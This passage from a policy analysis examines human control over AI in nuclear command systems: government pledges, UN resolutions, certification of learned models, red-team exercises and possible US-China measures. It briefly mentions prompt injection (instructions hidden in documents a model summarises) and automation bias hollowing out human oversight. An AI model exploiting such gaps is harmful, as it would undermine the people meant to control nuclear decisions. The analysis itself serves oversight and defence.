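Automated conventional forces could also break a ceasefire. Suppose software proposes a new target every minute, and drones attack the approved ones. If the ceasefire order took an hour to reach every unit, the software could propose 60 more targets, one of which might be a radar that the enemy used to watch for nuclear missiles. Advisory software that had not been updated about the ceasefire might also keep recommending strikes to officers who had no reason to doubt it.

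Commanders could use the approach of the "Fail Safe" bombers and give drones and AI agents permission to attack for only 30 minutes at a time, so that they would stop unless someone renewed the permission. An enemy could then halt them by jamming the renewal signal. That risk is acceptable for most conventional operations but not for the whole nuclear force, because an enemy could prevent retaliation just by cutting communications.

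In 2025 testimony quoted by Hays, General Cotton promised a human in the loop for decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". Requiring a person to approve termination protects against software wrongly calling off a genuine order. Applying the same requirement to conventional drones and AI agents could be dangerous, because they would keep attacking if the person meant to stop them was dead or out of contact.

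## Laws, commitments and tests for human control

General Cotton's promise to keep a human in the loop repeated a policy in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Other governments have made similar promises, but these cover different steps between a warning and a launch, and none defines what a person has to do to be in control.

### What governments have promised

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge, and one of the oldest, in a joint paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The pledge therefore covers the warnings and briefings that reach a leader ("informing") as well as the launch message and the crews who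 carry it out ("executing"). But the paper is only a statement of policy, which each government can change at any time.

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no treaty, did not say where the decision begins and ends, and set up no way to check compliance.

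Under section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central sentence, which mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats this as the policy Biden and Xi agreed on. But the two texts barely overlap, because the Lima understanding is about making the decision to use nuclear weapons and section 1638 is mostly about what happens afterwards.

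Section 1638 is enacted law but has little legal force. Its heading begins "Sense of Congress", according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, and Congress normally uses that phrase for non-binding opinions. The operative word is "should", and the central sentence sets no penalty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, overstates its force in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by presenting it as a guarantee that final authorisation will stay under human control. Congress could create a binding restriction in a later defence act by refusing to fund particular uses of AI.

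The most detailed international text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands".

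The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Britain and France rejected a text that quotes their own 2022 pledge with approval. They may have objected to the rest of the text, which also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

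A second resolution from December 2025, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. It led to a meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The United States also voted against this resolution, and its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The objection was to the general resolution, so it is only indirect evidence of why the United States rejected the nuclear one.

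The NPT contains no rule about software. AI was among the subjects of its 2026 review cycle, which the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) assesses, but a review conference cannot amend the treaty. By custom, a conference adopts a final document only if no participating state objects, so any nuclear power taking part could block a sentence on AI. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

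States that have renounced nuclear weapons can agree on stronger language, but it does not bind the states that have them. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

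### Russia and China

Russia voted against both 2025 resolutions. In its papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it accepts that people should control such weapons but leaves the form of control to each state. Under that position, Russia could describe almost any arrangement as human control, including having officers in the Perimetr bunker. The papers cover autonomous weapons in general, so they are not a nuclear commitment.

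China has said more, and its clearest nuclear commitment is the sentence agreed in Lima, which its government also published. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China also called for weapon systems to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. It did not vote for resolution 80/23, but it did not oppose or abstain on the general resolution on military AI.

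*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the limits of the UN effort to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The voting record supports this. Nuclear powers have accepted only short pledges they wrote themselves, and they have rejected the one text that asks them to explain how they will keep those pledges.

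### Three cases

The wording matters more now than it did in 2022 because wider use of AI at STRATCOM makes it more important to know where human control has to begin. In March 2026 STRATCOM's current commander described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", in a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was talking about analysing large streams of data, not necessarily for nuclear decisions.

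The table applies four of the texts to three possible uses of AI. In each case, a person still performs the last action.

| Text | AI ranks the options the president sees | AI drafts the message a person releases | AI checks the authenticator and a person turns the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France | Covered, as "informing" | Covered, as "executing" | Covered, as "executing" |
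| Lima understanding, 2024 | Open, since the president still decides | Open, since the president has already decided | Open, since the president has already decided |
| Section 1638 | Open, apart from the general reference to safeguards | Covered, but a person releasing the message may be enough | Covered, both as validation and as human action |
| Resolution 80/23 | Covered if the ranking software counts as part of the command system | Covered | Covered |

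A law or commitment can cover a use of AI without forbidding it. The 2022 statement requires human control and involvement, but a government could argue that a staff officer who forwards an AI ranking is involved. Section 1638 states only that AI should not compromise the validation of messages, so a government could claim that a program that checks codes more accurately than a tired officer strengthens validation.

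A country could probably adopt all three uses and still claim to be keeping every promise in the table. The ranking is the easiest to defend, because outsiders would see the same presidential decision whether a planner or a language model produced the list. The ranking could also have the most influence on whether a strike happens, since the other two uses begin only after the president has decided.

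Small changes to the wording would close some of these gaps. A promise to maintain human control over "the assessment of an attack and the selection of options" would cover the ranking. A rule that two people must each compare the codes themselves would not allow someone to turn a key by relying on a green light instead. Governments have had four years to adopt such wording, and their vagueness is probably partly deliberate, because it keeps their options open.

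### Acting and judging

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the process can continue. A human on the loop watches the process and can stop it, but the process doesn't need their action to continue. Both terms describe the person's place in the process, but not whether the person could have reached a different conclusion from the machine.

A person could have judged otherwise only if all of the following were true:

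- they had information about the case that did not come through the software
- they had enough time to use it
- they had the authority to refuse or ask for more
- they could do so without expecting punishment

A president who sees only the three highest-ranked options does not meet the first condition, and neither does a crew member who turns a key only because a screen displays "valid". An officer who heard the president's words before reading an AI draft does meet it, although a minute may be too little time to compare the two. Major Hering's career shows that the last condition matters in practice too.

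The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that automation bias can in practice turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop. The person keeps formal control, but the software makes the decision while the person watches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that if AI has sped up everyone else's decisions, people may come to depend on it just to keep up.

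Approval records are weak evidence that officers check AI drafts. If an officer has approved 500 drafts out of 500, either the drafts were all correct or the officer was not reading them properly. A better test is to plant errors in exercises and count how many the officer stops. An officer who normally catches half of such errors would catch 15 or more out of 20 only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the officer catches more than half.

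Such a test would work well for message drafts, because the evaluators know which ones are wrong. Option rankings are much harder to test this way because they have no clear right answer, but evaluators could still remove a relevant option or reverse the ranking and see whether the participants notice. The president would be the hardest person to test, since presidents seldom take part in full nuclear exercises and an aide standing in for them may behave differently.

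### How a component earns nuclear certification

Nuclear certification is an official finding that equipment, software, procedures and people can perform a nuclear task safely, securely and reliably. The details vary between services. In the Air Force, certifying a new piece of software works roughly like this:

1. Engineers write down what the software must do and what it must never do, including contribute to an unauthorised or accidental launch.
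2. The developer links each requirement to a part of the code and a test.
3. If the software could affect critical functions such as arming, launching or targeting, a team independent of the developer searches the code for errors and malicious instructions.
4. Officials approve one exact version and add it to a list of certified equipment.
5. Units train on that version and pass inspections, and any later change goes back for review.

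A learned model fits badly at almost every step. Engineers can require a warning program to "distinguish a missile from a space launch", but no line of code in a learned model does this. Neither the developer nor an independent team searching the code could link the requirement to anything specific.

Reviewers would have to rely much more on testing, and test results apply only to the version tested. By the earlier calculation, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If developers updated the model every month and nobody could show that the old results still applied, testers would have to run about 100 realistic trials a day. They would also have to rely largely on guesswork to decide what a realistic trial of a nuclear attack looks like.

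The military could instead freeze the model so that its certification remains useful. But adversaries would still build new missiles, sensors would get new software, and researchers would publish new ways to fool models of that type. If the supplier releases a version every three months and certification lasts five years, the crew would end up 20 versions behind. They would at least know which version they had, which is not true of a model that a company hosts and updates on its own servers.

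Another approach is to certify a small, conventional program that stands between the model and the rest of the system. For example, the program could let the model flag a suspicious message but not change or delete one. Engineers could prove that the program works, and it would protect the network from some of the model's failures. But it would let through a false warning from the model if the warning was correctly formatted, and a person would have to catch it.

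### Reviews, frameworks and red teams

Fail-safe reviews examine the whole nuclear enterprise for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could cause the use of nuclear weapons. A commission conducted one such review, and its 1992 report led the Navy to lock up the submarine captain's key. Congress called for a new independent review in the defence act for 2022.

A review like this is best at finding problems that span organisations. For example, the office that buys warning software may not know that planners and an intelligence agency use the same AI model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need people from both groups, and access to classified systems and the companies' models. It would miss anything that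 changed after it finished, so a review every five years would suit missile silos much better than language models, which change faster.

Another country could confirm that a government had appointed reviewers and could read any public summary, but it could not confirm their findings. A retired captain has described the submarine lock in detail, but other governments have to trust that account because they cannot go aboard to inspect the lock.

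The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a framework for assessing the risks of individual uses of AI before deployment. STRATCOM would write it with Pentagon policy offices, the military research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would carry it out. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts, using data that resemble its real task, and would test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which makes many of the main decisions about modernising the arsenal.

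The tests with tired operators are the best part of this proposal, because they measure how well the person and the software perform together. Earlier experiments suggest that good software alone is not enough. But such a framework applies only to systems that someone has declared nuclear. It could miss a chatbot that a staff officer uses to summarize a report, and it would do little about two tools that are each acceptable alone but make the same mistake. The Pentagon could publish the test methods for rivals to use on their own systems, but rivals would have to take the Pentagon's results on trust.

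In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and try to make a system fail. They might feed false data to a warning model, hide instructions in a document that a language model will summarise, or test whether an officer will release a corrupted order. This catches practical weaknesses that a document review would miss, but not attacks that the team never thinks of.

Two separate teams can produce a rough estimate of what is left. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. If the teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

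20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. This method fails if the teams think alike. If both used the same AI model to search and 14 of their findings overlapped, the estimated total would be about 21, and they would have found 21. Almost no flaws would seem to remain, but both teams might have missed the same ones.

Red-team exercises are also the least suitable of these remedies for sharing, because an adversary could use a list of ways to break a warning system. Two governments could run a joint exercise on an invented system. This would spread good methods without revealing anything about either government's real system, but it would not verify anything about those systems.

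### Labels on AI inputs

Disclosure would help because AI material can end up in a briefing unlabelled. If labels named the model and the original source, software could warn an officer when two apparently separate reports came from the same model or photograph.

Labelling would not catch a false statement that someone had labelled correctly. It would also miss undisclosed use, such as an analyst asking a chatbot for help and typing out the answer, though access logs on classified networks could catch some of this. A plain "AI-assisted" label would become less useful as AI spread, because if 95 per cent of reports carried it, a commander would have almost no reason to treat a labelled report differently.

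Other states could not verify the labels without seeing the intelligence reports, so the labels are worth adopting only if they improve a country's own decisions. They probably do, because a government has a strong interest in knowing whether its evidence of an attack comes from one source or five, whatever its rivals do.

### Bans by function

Lawmakers could ban AI from particular tasks instead of setting a standard for how well it must perform them. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in Congress in 2023, would have barred federal money for autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. A more detailed ban might prohibit any machine-learning model from authorising, authenticating, releasing or blocking an order.

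This would rule out the third case in the table, where AI checks the authenticator, but ordinary software can do that job. It would also rule out most forms of automated retaliation. A ban is easier to apply than a performance standard because officials only have to determine what a model does, without judging whether it is accurate enough.

The ban would not stop AI from ranking the president's options unless it mentioned ranking. Even then, staff might ask a model to "compare" the options or describe the likely result of each, which could influence the president just as much. Lawmakers could ban all AI analysis of nuclear options, but planners would then lose tools that help them find dangerous reactions years before a crisis.

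The main weakness of a ban between rivals is that it is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government can copy or replace software in minutes. Visitors to a launch centre might confirm that it has two key switches, but to rule out a hidden way around them, they would have to examine the electronics and code, which no nuclear power would allow. A ban within one country is more credible because auditors with security clearances can examine the system, and officials who break the law risk being exposed by colleagues.

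### What Washington and Beijing could do

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements need to turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. Resolution 80/23 calls for similar "confidence-building measures", steps that make a country's behaviour easier for others to understand or predict.

The United States and China could start by agreeing on what "the decision" means in their Lima understanding. It could mean only the leader's final yes or no, or it could also include assessing the attack and choosing the options, which would cover much more than the wording suggests. Each government could publish a short list of tasks that a person always performs, such as judging that an attack is real, choosing the response and releasing the order.

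They could also agree to tell each other when a software fault causes a visible change in nuclear readiness. In 1979, a test scenario set off a false alarm, and US fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. If AI caused a similar alarm today, China might see aircraft take off without knowing why. A prompt message would not prove that the alarm was over, but China could check it against what its own satellites and radars showed as the aircraft returned. This is one of the few measures that the other side could partly verify.

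Officers from both countries could work through an imaginary crisis in which one side's AI reports an attack but that side's radars detect nothing. Each side would learn how the other might respond and what it would want to be told, without either having to describe its real procedures. Like a published list, such an exercise reduces misunderstanding but does not stop a government from lying.

Conditions for new agreements are poor. The Arms Control Association notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and China was never part of it. A small step that doesn't need inspectors is therefore more realistic than a treaty on software. It would have some value even without verification, because officials have to settle their own disagreements about a rule before they can write it down.

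### Secrets and lost safety gains

Governments have two good reasons to resist detailed limits. First, a published rule might help an enemy. If the United States announced that a person must compare every radar track with satellite data before passing on a warning, an attacker would learn where the process is slowest and could try to overload it. Second, a rule might stop the military from using technology that makes nuclear war less likely, such as software that could recognise a false alarm sooner and spare a president from having to decide whether to launch.

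Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's mission to the UN, acknowledged that AI could process data faster and identify threats more accurately, but he worried that the same speed could leave people less time to deliberate and calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

The secrecy objection applies to some details but not to the basic rules. The Pentagon already publishes the two-person rule, the existence of coded locks and the one-in-a-billion standard for accidental detonation without revealing the codes. It could also publish a rule that two people must judge a warning using data that no shared model has processed, without naming the sensors or giving the timing. Resolution 80/23 asks states to report their measures only "without prejudice to national security".

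The safety objection is a better argument against broad bans than against limits on what a model may do with its output. A model that flags likely false alarms to officers offers most of the benefit even if it cannot cancel an alarm. A correct flag gives the officers a reason to check the other sensors, and if the flag is wrong, they can still see the original data and continue.

This does not remove the trade-off completely, because checking a correct warning still takes time. A government that insists on being able to launch its land-based missiles under attack will want fewer checks, while one prepared to rely on its submarines can accept much stricter limits on AI.
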